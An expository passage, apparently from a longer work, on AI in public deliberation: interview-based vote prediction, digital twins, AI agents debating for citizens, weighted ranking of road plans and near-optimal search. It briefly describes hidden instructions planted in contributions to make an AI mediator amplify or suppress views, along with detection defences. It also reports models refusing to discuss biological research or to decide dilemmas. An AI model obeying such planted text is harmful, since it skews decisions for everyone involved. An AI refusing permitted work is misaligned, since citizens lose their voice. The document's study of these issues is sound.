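The system has two parts. The first is a 45-minute spoken interview in which an AI asks a person about her life and her views on three workplace issues. A language model then predicts from the transcript how strongly she would support a given proposal. The second part displays everyone interviewed as figures on a chart, arranged by predicted support and by how relevant their experiences are. Users first look at three people with low, medium and high support. They can read and listen to extracts from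 each person's interview, and they guess how that person would vote.

For the experiment, the researchers recruited 181 American workers online. About half had taken the interview and about half saw the chart, so there were four groups: both, interview only, chart only and neither. All of them voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones. The researchers told every participant that the decision had gone against their vote.

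Seeing the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but this was not quite significant at the 5% level. Views on the proposals hardly changed. As in the Swedish classrooms, opinions of the process improved more than willingness to accept the result.

The interview mainly made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, and had no clear effect on trust. One participant explained being heard as "When it went my way... they must have listened." This suggests that such ratings may partly reflect whether people got the outcome they wanted.

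The chart's large effects also apply only to people who had not taken the interview. Among those who had, the estimated gain in trust was about 0.18 standard deviations, because the interview and the chart together had much less effect than their separate effects would suggest. Fulay and colleagues suspect that people who had spent 45 minutes explaining themselves felt more invested and took the loss harder. The disappointed members of the French climate convention may have reacted similarly. If so, a ministry could do more good by letting the wider public hear from a few hundred interviewees than by interviewing everyone and then overruling many of them.

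The study is too small to settle this, with 42 to 48 people in each group. The decisions were simulated, so nobody's wages or job prospects depended on them. Participants who saw no chart received only the result and a brief justification, and almost any information about other people might have improved on that. The design also can't separate the effect of the voices from the effect of the support figures, and participants did not talk to each other.

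The experiment also shows how someone could misuse the system. To make each defeat believable, the researchers chose which interviewees appeared on the chart so that average support matched the planned result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly favoured it. Some participants rightly suspected that the vote percentages were not real, but stopped doubting them after hearing their own recordings and concluding, correctly, that the profiles were genuine.

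Perceived legitimacy therefore rose even though the decision had no rightful basis. A transport ministry could use real interviews in the same way, by showing opponents of a toll a selection of its sympathetic supporters. To rule this out, an independent body would need access to all the interviews and the power to check that the people shown were a fair sample of the participants.

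## AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf

An AI mediator saves the organisers' time, but participants still have to read and write for every question. An AI representative would save participants' time too. Before a debate on the toll, an agent would ask a driver how she travels and what she can afford. It would then argue for her in a discussion with other residents' agents, while another AI system redrafted the policy after each round. She would not need to attend, and her agent could join a hundred other debates that week. Each agent speaks for one person, who can check what it said in her name, whereas the oracle predicts the vote of a whole assembly.

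### Digital twins

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed a simpler version, "augmented democracy", in a 2018 talk. He explains in *Augmented Democracy* that each citizen would have a "digital twin", software that predicts how she would vote on a bill before parliament. She would supply the data, correct wrong predictions and choose the algorithm from an open market. Hidalgo thinks direct democracy fails because people have too little time and attention. Madrid, for example, let residents decide how to spend €30 million, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. He wanted unofficial experiments that would start public debates, and he rejected handing democracy over to a senate of digital twins.

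Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested how well language models can predict people's choices between policy proposals. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

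The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons than the assumption that everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own side, so they picked up some views that cross party lines. But all six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for college graduates than for everyone else. Sometimes a model also changed its answer when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

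A twin that is right 77% of the time would get ten out of ten such choices right only about 7% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Newer models that have interviewed the person should do better, because an interview gives them more information than a handful of demographic facts. The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were, and adding the models' predictions for other volunteers raised that to about 75%.

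Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, proposed a different test, under which an agent represents someone well if the group reaches the same result as it would have if she had taken part. They showed that language models can be trained to represent people in this sense in small groups looking for consensus. However, the test becomes too easy as groups grow. In a vote among a million people, an agent that voted at random would almost never change the result, so it would almost always pass the test despite being a poor representative.

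### Habermolt: agents that join debates by themselves

*Habermolt* describes a public website of the same name where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each user's agent interviews her and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open debates, joins those it judges it has sufficient notes for, and writes an opinion for her. It can also propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks the statements other agents propose. The site then picks the winning statement by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

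The agents' opinions tended to sound the same. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions in the same debate had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes, and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The models may have given their usual answer where they lacked information about a user, which would make a debate among thousands of agents much less diverse than it looked.

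Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions. Yet of the 91 users for whom the site's own agents had written opinions, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Correcting the notes does not change the agent's past contributions, so users whose agents contribute often have more to fix.

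Habermolt's developers compared its method with nine others on ten debates, using two AI models as judges. Habermolt's method was best at producing statements that fitted the users' views, but its winning statements scored only 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on. A city council would need more concrete statements to set a toll. A single language model told to be specific scored 2.9 to 3.9 on the same measure, but one judge found its statements much less representative.

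### Three ways to have a say

Google DeepMind researchers met the same problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026). They first had agents representing invented people write rules for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 debates ended at the earliest round allowed because the agents already agreed. The invented people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it 69% of the time in the policy of a group they had played no part in.

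The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. They recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety policy. For example, the priorities on AI and the economy were growth, protecting human jobs, taxing AI companies and a universal basic income.

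Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

- **Single AI:** An AI policy writer asked her three questions, took account of interviews with four invented people, and wrote the budget by itself.
- **AI representatives:** An agent asked her three questions and then spoke for her in three rounds of discussion with four other agents. The policy writer produced a new draft after each round.
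- **Direct discussion:** She skipped the interview and joined the discussion herself, alongside four AI agents playing invented people.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. The single AI averaged 6.1, representatives 6.9 and direct discussion 7.6. Participants had also rated each process during and immediately after it. The table shows how far representatives and direct discussion scored above the single AI, in standard deviations.

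| What participants rated | Representatives | Direct discussion | Share of the gap that representatives recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Satisfaction straight after it | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Procedural justice straight after it | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction at the end, comparing all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |

Anthis and colleagues highlight the 68% and 82% figures. The 68% is the most favourable of the three satisfaction results, and a fairer summary is that representatives recovered roughly half of the gap.

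The result for procedural justice (also called procedural fairness) is stronger. Representatives and direct discussion did not differ statistically significantly, and direct discussion's true advantage is probably no more than 0.12 standard deviations. The measure averaged five questions, about the participant's influence, consistency, bias, accurate information and ethical standards, so it could hide a drop on the influence question.

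Participants generally thought that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and accounting for those judgements explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction, so misrepresentation does not explain why people preferred direct discussion. This fits Lind and Tyler's view that people value speaking for its own sake. Some also wanted their agent to fight harder. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and people with less cooperative agents favoured representatives more, relative to direct discussion, than the average participant did.

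### How far the result reaches

Every process in the experiment included some public input, since even the single AI interviewed the participant and used her answers. The experiment therefore measures what people gain from having an agent argue for them after they have been consulted. A toll that an AI system chose without any public consultation or deliberation might score much lower than 6.1.

The wording of the final question may also have put the single AI at a disadvantage. It described the single-AI process as one in which an agent "reasoned by itself without any additional input", and did not mention the interview. It described the representative as an agent "who advocated for your views". The questionnaires given right after each process partly avoided this problem, and representatives still scored higher on them.

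In the direct discussions, each participant talked with four AI agents and no other humans. Participants split about evenly when asked to choose between representatives and a discussion among humans, but the study did not let them try a discussion among humans. The exchanges were also short. Each representative sent only three messages and was told to keep most messages to 5 to 15 words.

The budgets had no real-world consequences, and the researchers did not tell any participants that their side had lost. In the Swedish experiments, people's judgements of a process depended heavily on whether they got the outcome they wanted. A driver whose agent argued well and lost might be much less satisfied than these participants, and the study did not measure whether she would go along with the toll.

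### Who gets more influence

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented invented people, to find out what gives one person more influence than another. They scored each person by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 30, 20, 30 and 20, the two budgets would overlap by 80%, so that person would score 80.

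A person had more influence if she told her agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific percentages, but telling it to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Agents that spoke later in each round also had more influence. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on any of the four other models, and agents built on Mistral Large had less.

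The same factors mattered when the researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions using only Google's Gemini models. On average, a person's score was 6.2 points higher for her own group's budget than for budgets from groups where she had no agent. This gap is a useful benchmark because it shows how much having a representative is worth.

| Difference between two people's agents | Difference in score, in points |
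|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words, not 5 | about 3.4 |
| Lowest setting for cooperation, not the highest | about 3.1 |
| Asks for the person's preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaks last in each round, not first | about 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model, not the least | 1.3 |

Someone who told her agent to write long messages could thus gain more than 1.5 times the average benefit of having an agent, without having better reasons or more supporters.

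Giving each citizen one agent does not give them equal influence in the way that democracies try to do with one vote each, because agents can have different instructions and run on different models. A motoring organisation could give its members tested instructions for their agents, and richer residents could pay for a better model. If everyone learned the same tricks, the advantage would disappear, but the discussion would then consist of long-winded agents that refused to compromise. In the human study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about people manipulating such a system.

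Organisers could remove some of these advantages by limiting message length, rotating the speaking order and running every agent on the same model. But a single model's blind spots would then affect everyone. The researchers had to drop 53 discussions because a model refused to talk about biological research, and a citizen whose agent refuses to discuss a subject has no voice on it.

Cooperation is harder to regulate. Someone who would lose her job because of the toll has good reason to want a stubborn agent, and a rule that made all agents equally agreeable would favour people who cared less. Human discussions have similar problems, since confident and high-status people tend to dominate them. The agents spoke under aliases and took equal turns, which removes some of those advantages. Nobody has compared the agents' discussions with town meetings, so it is unknown whether they are more equal.

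Participants could also attack the system by hiding instructions to the AI in their contributions, so that it amplifies their view or suppresses others. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated such attacks and found that their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the rhetoric the attackers used. He also tested defences that detect the hidden instructions and train the model to resist them.

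*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examined AI voting on behalf of people who abstain. Voting methods designed to be fairer than simple majority rule were less sensitive to the AI's biases and inconsistencies, but the study concluded that nothing can replace people taking part.

### Can an absent person change her mind?

Deliberation is supposed to do more than add up the opinions people already have. The political theorist Bernard Manin argued in the 1980s that a decision's legitimacy comes from the way people form their wills during deliberation, not from wills they had already settled. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) explicitly object to AI representatives on the grounds that people have to be engaged to change their preferences, gain empathy and justify themselves to others. They conclude that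 AI should help people deliberate rather than deliberate for them. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) likewise argue that language models should be kept well away from formal decisions, because automating parts of the democratic process that are valuable in themselves destroys that value.

An agent that changes its position during a debate can stop representing the views of the person it speaks for. In the DeepMind study, an agent could soften its stance if the discussion undermined a reason its person had given, though it could not accept a proposal in that person's name. Suppose a driver opposes a toll because she thinks it will not reduce accidents, and her agent stops objecting after it is given good evidence that it will. The record of the debate then shows one fewer opponent, although the driver, who has not seen the evidence, is as opposed as before. Lafont's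 complaint about blind deference applies here, since the driver has no reasons of her own for the view her agent now puts forward.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose agents that vote for people who own shares through investment funds. They suggest that such agents could eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had far more time and knowledge. Her votes would then be better informed, but nobody could easily check the prediction, because the better-informed investor does not exist. The research team, which includes Landemore, who defends democracy by its results, admits that the proposal mostly adds up individual views and is not deliberation. The team also worries that people who delegate everything will lose interest in the decisions.

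The DeepMind participants' own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points over the course of direct discussion and 13.9 points when representatives spoke for them, a small but statistically significant difference. Part of both changes may be noise, since people who divide up a budget twice rarely give the same numbers. The study had no group that simply answered twice, so it cannot show how much of the change came from hearing arguments. More importantly, the researchers paid participants to follow the discussion and asked for their reactions after each round, so even those with representatives were not absent.

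In Manin's own theory, people who only listen can still deliberate. Niesen (2025) explains in a review of Manin's collected essays that he admired the assemblies of ancient Athens, where a few speakers argued against each other and everyone else listened and then voted. The listeners inwardly weighed the case against their own side, and Manin thought this was enough to make the decision deliberative. By that standard, a driver who reads a debate between agents and then votes on the toll has deliberated, even if she wrote nothing. The debate would have to include real attacks on her position, which the agreeable agents that some participants liked might not provide.

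The objection succeeds against agents that settle a question while their users do something else, but it is much weaker against agents that argue in front of people who then decide. Following the argument, however, takes up the time that agents were meant to save. Experience with Habermolt suggests that few people would read what their agents did, and some would never have taken part anyway. When the fund manager Vanguard offered investors a choice of voting policies, only 2% of those eligible signed up. For the other 98%, an agent that asks three questions may be better than not taking part at all.

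A city could send every resident a short summary of the debate, including the best argument against the position her agent took, and ask her to confirm or change her vote. It could then publish the confirmed votes separately from those that agents cast for residents who never replied. If a road toll won only because of the unconfirmed votes, the council and the drivers who opposed the toll would know that its majority depended on agents' predictions.

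## Why the best policy depends on how goals are weighted

A road plan involves the same kind of trade-off as the fixed budgets in Google DeepMind's experiment with AI representatives, even if nobody has written the trade-off down. Choosing a different trade-off can change which plan ranks first.

### Four transport plans

Suppose an AI system has searched thousands of road plans and the ministry is considering four of them. The system has scored each plan from 0 to 10 on emissions, household cost and travel time. Higher scores are better, so a 10 on household cost means the plan costs households very little. Environmental groups campaign for low emissions, anti-poverty groups for low household costs, and commuters for short journeys.

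| Plan | Emissions | Household cost | Travel time | Total with equal weights | Total if household cost counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: high toll, new rail line | 10 | 2 | 7 | **6.33** | 4.60 |
| B: no toll, cheaper buses | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5.67 | **7.00** |
| C: lower toll with discounts, more buses | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| D: lower toll, no discounts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last two columns are weighted sums. The ministry gives each goal a weight between 0 and 1, and the three weights add up to 1. It multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

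total = (w₁ × emissions) + (w₂ × household cost) + (w₃ × travel time)

With equal weights, A scores (10 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 6.33 and wins. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, A scores 2 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 4.6, and B wins with 7. The forecasts are the same in both cases. A government could announce either winner as the best plan the AI system found, and an auditor who checked the data and the arithmetic would find no mistake.

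D loses under any weights because C scores higher on every goal, so the ministry can drop D without judging which goal matters most. A plan is Pareto-efficient when no other plan does better on one goal without doing worse on another, which is true of A, B and C but not D. An AI system that searches thousands of plans can do a lot of good just by removing plans like D. But even this step depends on the list of goals. If D is by far the quietest plan and the ministry forgot about noise, people who live beside the road have a good case for bringing it back.

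Choosing between A, B and C does require weights. If emissions and travel time count equally, A wins when household cost counts for less than about 38.5% of the total, C wins between that figure and 40%, and B wins above 40%. Of all possible combinations of the three weights, 60% favour A, 37.5% favour B and 2.5% favour C. A system that reports only the winner would almost never mention C, even though C scores only about 5% less than A when all three weights are equal and gives every group a 6.

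If C were slightly weaker, scoring 5.8 on every goal, it would still be Pareto-efficient, since A does worse on household cost and B does worse on emissions and travel time. But it would never win, because under any weights either A or B would score at least 5.88. A ministry that ranks plans by weighted sums can therefore miss a moderate plan, however many weights it tries.

### Why equal weights are not neutral

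Equal weights can still favor one plan, because their effect depends on how officials define the scales. Suppose a 10 on emissions stands for a 20% cut. If officials decide that it should stand for a 40% cut instead, every emissions score halves, although the plans themselves are the same. With the weights still equal, the winner changes to B, which scores 5.17, while C scores 5.00 and A scores 4.67.

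Analysts try to avoid this problem by asking people to compare specific improvements. In the swing method, a person imagines a plan that does as badly as possible on every goal. She says which goal she would most like to raise from its worst level to its best, and how much the other improvements matter by comparison. Her weights then refer to actual amounts in tonnes, euros and minutes.

The ministry would still have to combine different people's weights. Suppose two-thirds of residents weight the three goals equally, while the rest give household cost 0.6 and the other goals 0.2 each. The two-thirds would choose A, so A would win a vote. But if the ministry averages everyone's weights, household cost counts for about 42% and B wins. Unlike a vote, which counts everyone's first choice equally, averaging takes account of how strongly people feel. Each method has defenders, and a government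 cannot determine from the data which one it should use.

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, collected weights from people with a stake in a real decision. Ruhr University Bochum, a German campus that uses about as much energy as 12,000 households, must find a carbon-free energy supply by 2045. The team interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and climate campaigners, about what mattered to them. The team turned the answers into 11 measures, such as running costs and the number of lorries delivering fuel, and generated 691 possible plans. Second interviews with most participants produced 11 sets of weights.

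When the team ranked the plans by each person's weights, no plan was in everyone's top 10%. The cheapest plan, which a conventional model would have recommended, ranked between about 50th and 200th and was in the top 10% for only three of the 11 people. People from the same part of the university did not necessarily agree with one another, so a ministry can't safely guess someone's weights from their group. My example greatly simplifies real politics by having each group care about one goal.

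Most participants also objected to the weighted sum itself, because it lets a very good score on one goal fully make up for a very bad score on another. So Bergup and colleagues used a formula that penalises uneven scores. With equal weights, this formula would put C first among the four transport plans, with 6.0 against 5.4 for A. A government therefore has to justify its formula as well as its weights.

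### Searching for plans that are nearly as good

Researchers developed modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) in the early 1980s to find plans that are very different from the best one but almost as good. A search for only the best plan would miss them.

The analyst first finds the best plan by some main measure, usually the lowest cost. She then sets a margin, called the slack, such as 10% above that cost, and rules out everything more expensive. Among the remaining plans, she searches for the one with as much as possible of some feature, such as wind power, then the one with as little as possible, and repeats this for other features. In symbols, each search

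minimises Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f*

where f* is the lowest cost, ε is the slack, and each xᵢ is the amount of one feature in the plan. The weights wᵢ only push the search in different directions, and do not express how much anyone values a feature.

In the transport example, with equal weights and a slack of 10%, this approach would keep A and C but narrowly exclude B, which scores 10.5% below A.

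*Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality* (Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2022) applies the method to Europe's whole energy system. It presents 441 carbon-neutral designs that import no energy, all within 10% of the lowest cost. The designs use anywhere from almost none to all of the available biofuel, and electricity provides between 4% and 100% of heating. Road transport is less flexible, since electric vehicles cover at least 53% of it in every design.

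The team also measured nine things that people might want to keep low, such as biofuel use and electricity imports. At most four of the nine could stay close to their lowest level at once. To use little biofuel, for example, Europe would have to electrify its heating and control when cars charge. Choosing the cheapest design settles these questions without anyone discussing them, based on a cost difference that may well be smaller than the error in the forecast.

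Accepting a slightly higher cost can leave a wide choice of policies. *Near-optimal solutions for carbon capture, conversion, storage, and removal strategies* (2026) found that several ways of capturing, storing and using carbon would let Europe reach net zero for at most 5% more than the lowest cost.

MGA can also show where people agree. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) compares many near-optimal plans to find "must-haves", which every plan contains, and "must-avoids", which none does. In Bochum, the 691 plans alone revealed no useful must-haves, but a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre appeared at full capacity in every participant's top 10% of plans. The university could start on these two large parts while people still disagreed about the rest.

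The method still requires value judgments, because the analyst has to choose the main measure and the slack. Setting the slack at 10% amounts to deciding that people would accept a result at most 10% worse on the main measure in exchange for other benefits.

### Weights that come with a language model

Engel's tests of four leading models suggested that officials can't always replace a language model's built-in weighting of goals with instructions. An earlier, larger experiment in *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) shows in more detail how such instructions can fail.

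In one study, three OpenAI models gave 65,575 answers to 41 moral dilemmas, mostly versions of the trolley problem. Without any instruction, the models sacrificed a smaller group to save a larger one in 64% of answers, compared with 52% for people. The human figure is only a rough benchmark, because some of the data came from a website that offers the dilemmas as a game.

The researchers then told the models which principle to follow. One instruction, modelled on German constitutional law, was that human dignity forbids trading lives against one another. Another was to save as many lives as possible, and a third was to balance dignity against the number of lives saved. The table shows how often two of the models sacrificed the smaller group.

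| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Never trade lives | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity and lives saved | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 barely responded to the ban on trading lives, whereas o3-mini followed it closely. Neither model responded properly to the instruction to balance, and GPT-4 sacrificed people more often when told to balance than when given no instruction. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, refused to decide in 80% of the cases where the researchers told it to balance. This matters for policy because ministers usually want a balance between goals, and would much more rarely tell a system to ignore household cost entirely.

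These models are old, and o3-mini's response to the strict rule suggests that newer models follow instructions better. The dilemmas also have little in common with a toll, so the experiment can't show how a model would weigh emissions against travel time. But Engel and colleagues point out that the published documentation would not have warned a user about any of these failures.

Language models also show built-in priorities on more ordinary problems. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested models on dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums and found that they consistently put exploration and personal growth above benevolence and connection with others. The study covered personal advice, so the preference may not carry over to public policy.

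The priorities can also change with the wording of a question. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied details of moral dilemmas, such as the consequences or the relationships between the people involved, and nearly all of the 22 models they tested shifted their judgments. People do this too, often for good reasons. But two officials who describe the same road plan differently might get different recommendations without knowing why.

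Models are probably least reliable as a guide to public values on questions that divide people, which is where a government most needs help weighting goals. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real moral dilemmas. The models reproduced human judgments where most people agreed, but matched them much less well where people were divided.

Stating the weights explicitly helps, but may not be enough if a language model applies them. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which users can set the weight of any value, and notes that setting a weight to zero does not remove that value's influence on the output, because training has already shaped how the model reasons.

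A ministry can avoid part of this problem by using the language model to propose plans and forecast their effects, then calculating the ranking in a spreadsheet. Anyone could then change a weight and see how that affects the ranking. The model could still affect the result through the scores, for instance by measuring household cost for the average family when a toll mostly hurts the poorest. Comparing scores from several models would catch some of these choices, but not those that all the models share.

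### The case for a menu

A government's advisers could present several plans and state what each one gives up, instead of recommending one. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, distinguishes four roles for experts who advise on policy. American Scientist recounts his comparison of these roles to the ways a local might answer a visitor who asks where to eat. A "pure scientist" describes a healthy diet. A "science arbiter" answers whatever questions the visitor has. An "issue advocate" sends her to his favourite restaurant, and an "honest broker" tells her about all the restaurants so that she can choose.

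Pielke thinks open advocacy is healthy in a democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocates, who present their preferred policy as if science required it. A ministry that announces A as the optimum without mentioning the weights does much the same, even if nobody there meant to favour environmental groups over poor households.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, compare advisers to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. They argue that another reason to show several routes is that people can't sensibly settle their goals until they have seen what reaching them would involve. In their example, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest way relies heavily on bioenergy. Growing the crops could raise food prices and require clearing land, which would itself release greenhouse gases. The government might then add food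 security to its goals, or even reconsider the 2°C target.

Residents might say in a survey that emissions matter most, then change their minds when they see that plan A scores only 2 out of 10 on household cost. This is a serious objection to collecting weights in a survey and then letting an AI system find the best plan. A menu of plans lets residents change their minds before the government commits itself.

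Edenhofer and Kowarsch point out that a menu also makes it harder for politicians to present a policy as an "inherent necessity", because the government's own experts have published workable alternatives. They cite the 2014 report on cutting emissions by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, which explored several levels of ambition without recommending one.

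### Who writes the menu

Whoever writes the menu of options has power over the decision. If the ministry offers only C and D, any sensible cabinet will choose C, but if it offers only A and B, the cabinet can't choose C. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They suggest involving policymakers and other affected people in choosing which options to explore.

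Options can also be left out without any intention to manipulate. In Bochum, several participants said that a reliable supply was important, but the energy model did not represent reliability, so it did not affect the rankings. Participants also suggested storing heat and using waste heat from a nearby sewage works, but the team lacked the data to include either.

A computer search doesn't solve this, because no computer can generate every possible plan. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (2024) explains that modellers must decide which features to vary without knowing which trade-offs people care about. It proposes showing people a first set of designs, learning from what they choose, and searching for more designs like the chosen ones. The method worked in a simulated test on Portugal's energy system, but no real people took part.

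In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) asked 126 residents of Longyearbyen, about 5% of its population, to design the Arctic settlement's future energy supply from a very wide range of options. Longyearbyen is on Norway's Svalbard islands. Participants moved five sliders for investments such as wind power, solar power and heat storage, and a screen showed the effects on emissions, prices and other measures. A line on each slider marked the cheapest design.

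Most participants moved well away from the cheapest design, investing heavily in solar power and hydrogen storage, which that design did not use. The median participant's design cost 91% more than the cheapest one. When asked afterwards how much extra they would accept, participants gave a median answer of only 15%, and 47% had named electricity prices as a priority.

Vågerö and colleagues question how well participants understood the extra cost or who would pay it. The range of options may also have influenced their choices, since the sliders allowed designs costing up to 125% more than the cheapest. The Bochum team allowed no more than 30%, and under that limit most Longyearbyen participants could not have submitted the designs they did. A ministry that built such a tool for its road plan could raise or lower public support for expensive options by changing the limit.

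Too many options can also overwhelm people. Bergup and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Bochum campus in which participants found a large set of plans hard to interpret. Bergup's team therefore ranked the 691 plans by each participant's weights and looked only at the best 10%. That still left 69 plans per person, more than a cabinet would read.

Officials may not want to be given several options. Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge that some policymakers already have a favourite and do not want experts to challenge it. Better reasons are that ministers have little time and that in an emergency they need to know what to do. Pielke notes that an expert's proper role is different when a tornado is approaching than when a country is setting its abortion policy. If a busy minister gets 20 plans from an AI system, she may ask it which one to pick, and its built-in weights will then determine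 the choice.

Pielke advises leaving honest brokering to committees, because each individual has biases and few people know everything relevant to a policy. A single AI model has the same limitations. A small committee that included each of the main groups could decide which goals to score and which plans to show, and the AI system could search for plans.

### One recommendation with its weights

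A government could also publish one recommendation, the weights behind it, and the plans that would have won under other weights. For the road plan, the summary might read:

> The recommended plan is A. The ministry gave emissions, household cost and travel time equal weight. If household cost counted for more than 40%, with the other two goals weighted equally, B would come first. C scores 6 out of 10 on every goal and 5% less than A overall.

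This gives a minister an answer she can act on and opponents something specific to attack. An anti-poverty group could argue that household cost deserves more than 40% without questioning the traffic forecasts, and everyone would know that winning the argument would change the plan. For most readers, the 40% figure is more useful than the weights themselves, because it shows how much they would have to disagree with the ministry before they should prefer another plan.

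Some people will still accept whatever comes first on the list. The Longyearbyen experiment is somewhat reassuring because participants could see the cheapest design on every slider and most chose something else. But they were designing an imaginary system and would not have to live with the result, and the interface started them at a random point. A minister who would be blamed for overruling the advice has much less freedom.

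Ministers can also use published weights to disguise a decision they have already made. A minister who wants B can try different weights until B wins, then present them as her priorities. The ministry could prevent this by publishing the weights before it runs the search. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch's bioenergy example shows why people may have good reason to change their weights once they see the results. A reasonable solution is to allow changes but publish the original weights, the plan that ranked first under them, and the reason for each change. Voters could then judge whether the minister changed the weights because she learned something or because she wanted a different result.

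The ministry also needs a fixed rule for choosing the runners-up, or it could choose weak ones. It could show the plan that ranks first under each main group's own weights, plus one or two very different plans that score within a stated margin of the winner. In the transport example, this rule produces a short list of A, B and C. The ministry should also publish the plans it dropped, such as D, in case someone notices a goal it forgot.

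Participants in the German experiments on the EU budget and wind turbines never saw any weights, so the results are weak evidence of how the public would react to such a summary.

A single recommendation is most useful when the same plan wins under most of the weights that people hold. A recommendation of A is much weaker, because B overtakes it when the weight on household cost rises from a third to just over 40%, and few people could say with confidence that one of those weights is right and the other wrong. When the choice is this close, the government has good reason to present A and B as rival choices, or to use a rule that would pick a compromise such as C.

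## Compromise options: how to find them and when to offer them

A compromise option is a policy that gives every main side part of what it wants and no side its first choice. Transport plan C is an example. Environmental groups and commuters do better under A than under C, and anti-poverty groups do better under B. But C scores 6 for all three groups, whereas A scores only 2 for anti-poverty groups and B only 3 for environmental groups.

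### What makes something a compromise

The philosopher Simon May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, defines compromise as accepting a position you still think is worse than your own because other people disagree with you. Someone whose mind is changed by an argument has corrected her view instead. For example, an anti-poverty campaigner compromises if she still prefers policy B but supports policy C because B has no chance of passing, but not if she becomes convinced that C would help poor households more.

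Consensus means everyone endorses a policy on its merits. In a compromise, as Zanetti (2011) observes, the parties agree to an option that does not entirely convince them. Bargaining is one way to reach a compromise, and its result depends on what each side could do without a deal. A motoring organisation that can block the roads will probably gain more from bargaining than residents with asthma.

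If people disagree about the toll, splitting the difference by halving it and changing nothing else might produce something like D, which scores 5 on every goal. C also has a lower toll, but it adds discounts and more buses, so it does better than D for everyone. Good compromises often depend on details that matter a lot to one side and little to the others. An AI system that searches thousands of plans is well placed to find such compromises.

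A moderate policy can also be someone's first choice. May gives the example of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose position on abortion gave weight to both women's autonomy and the sanctity of life. He defended it as the right answer, not as a compromise between two sides. Similarly, a minister who believes in treating all three groups evenly gives up nothing by adopting C.

### Four rules, two winners

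Suppose that each group makes up a third of the population and cares only about its own goal. Here is how the plans do under four rules:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (groups that rank the plan first) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Highest total score | 19 | 17 | 18 | A |
| Highest score for the worst-off group | 2 | 3 | 6 | C |
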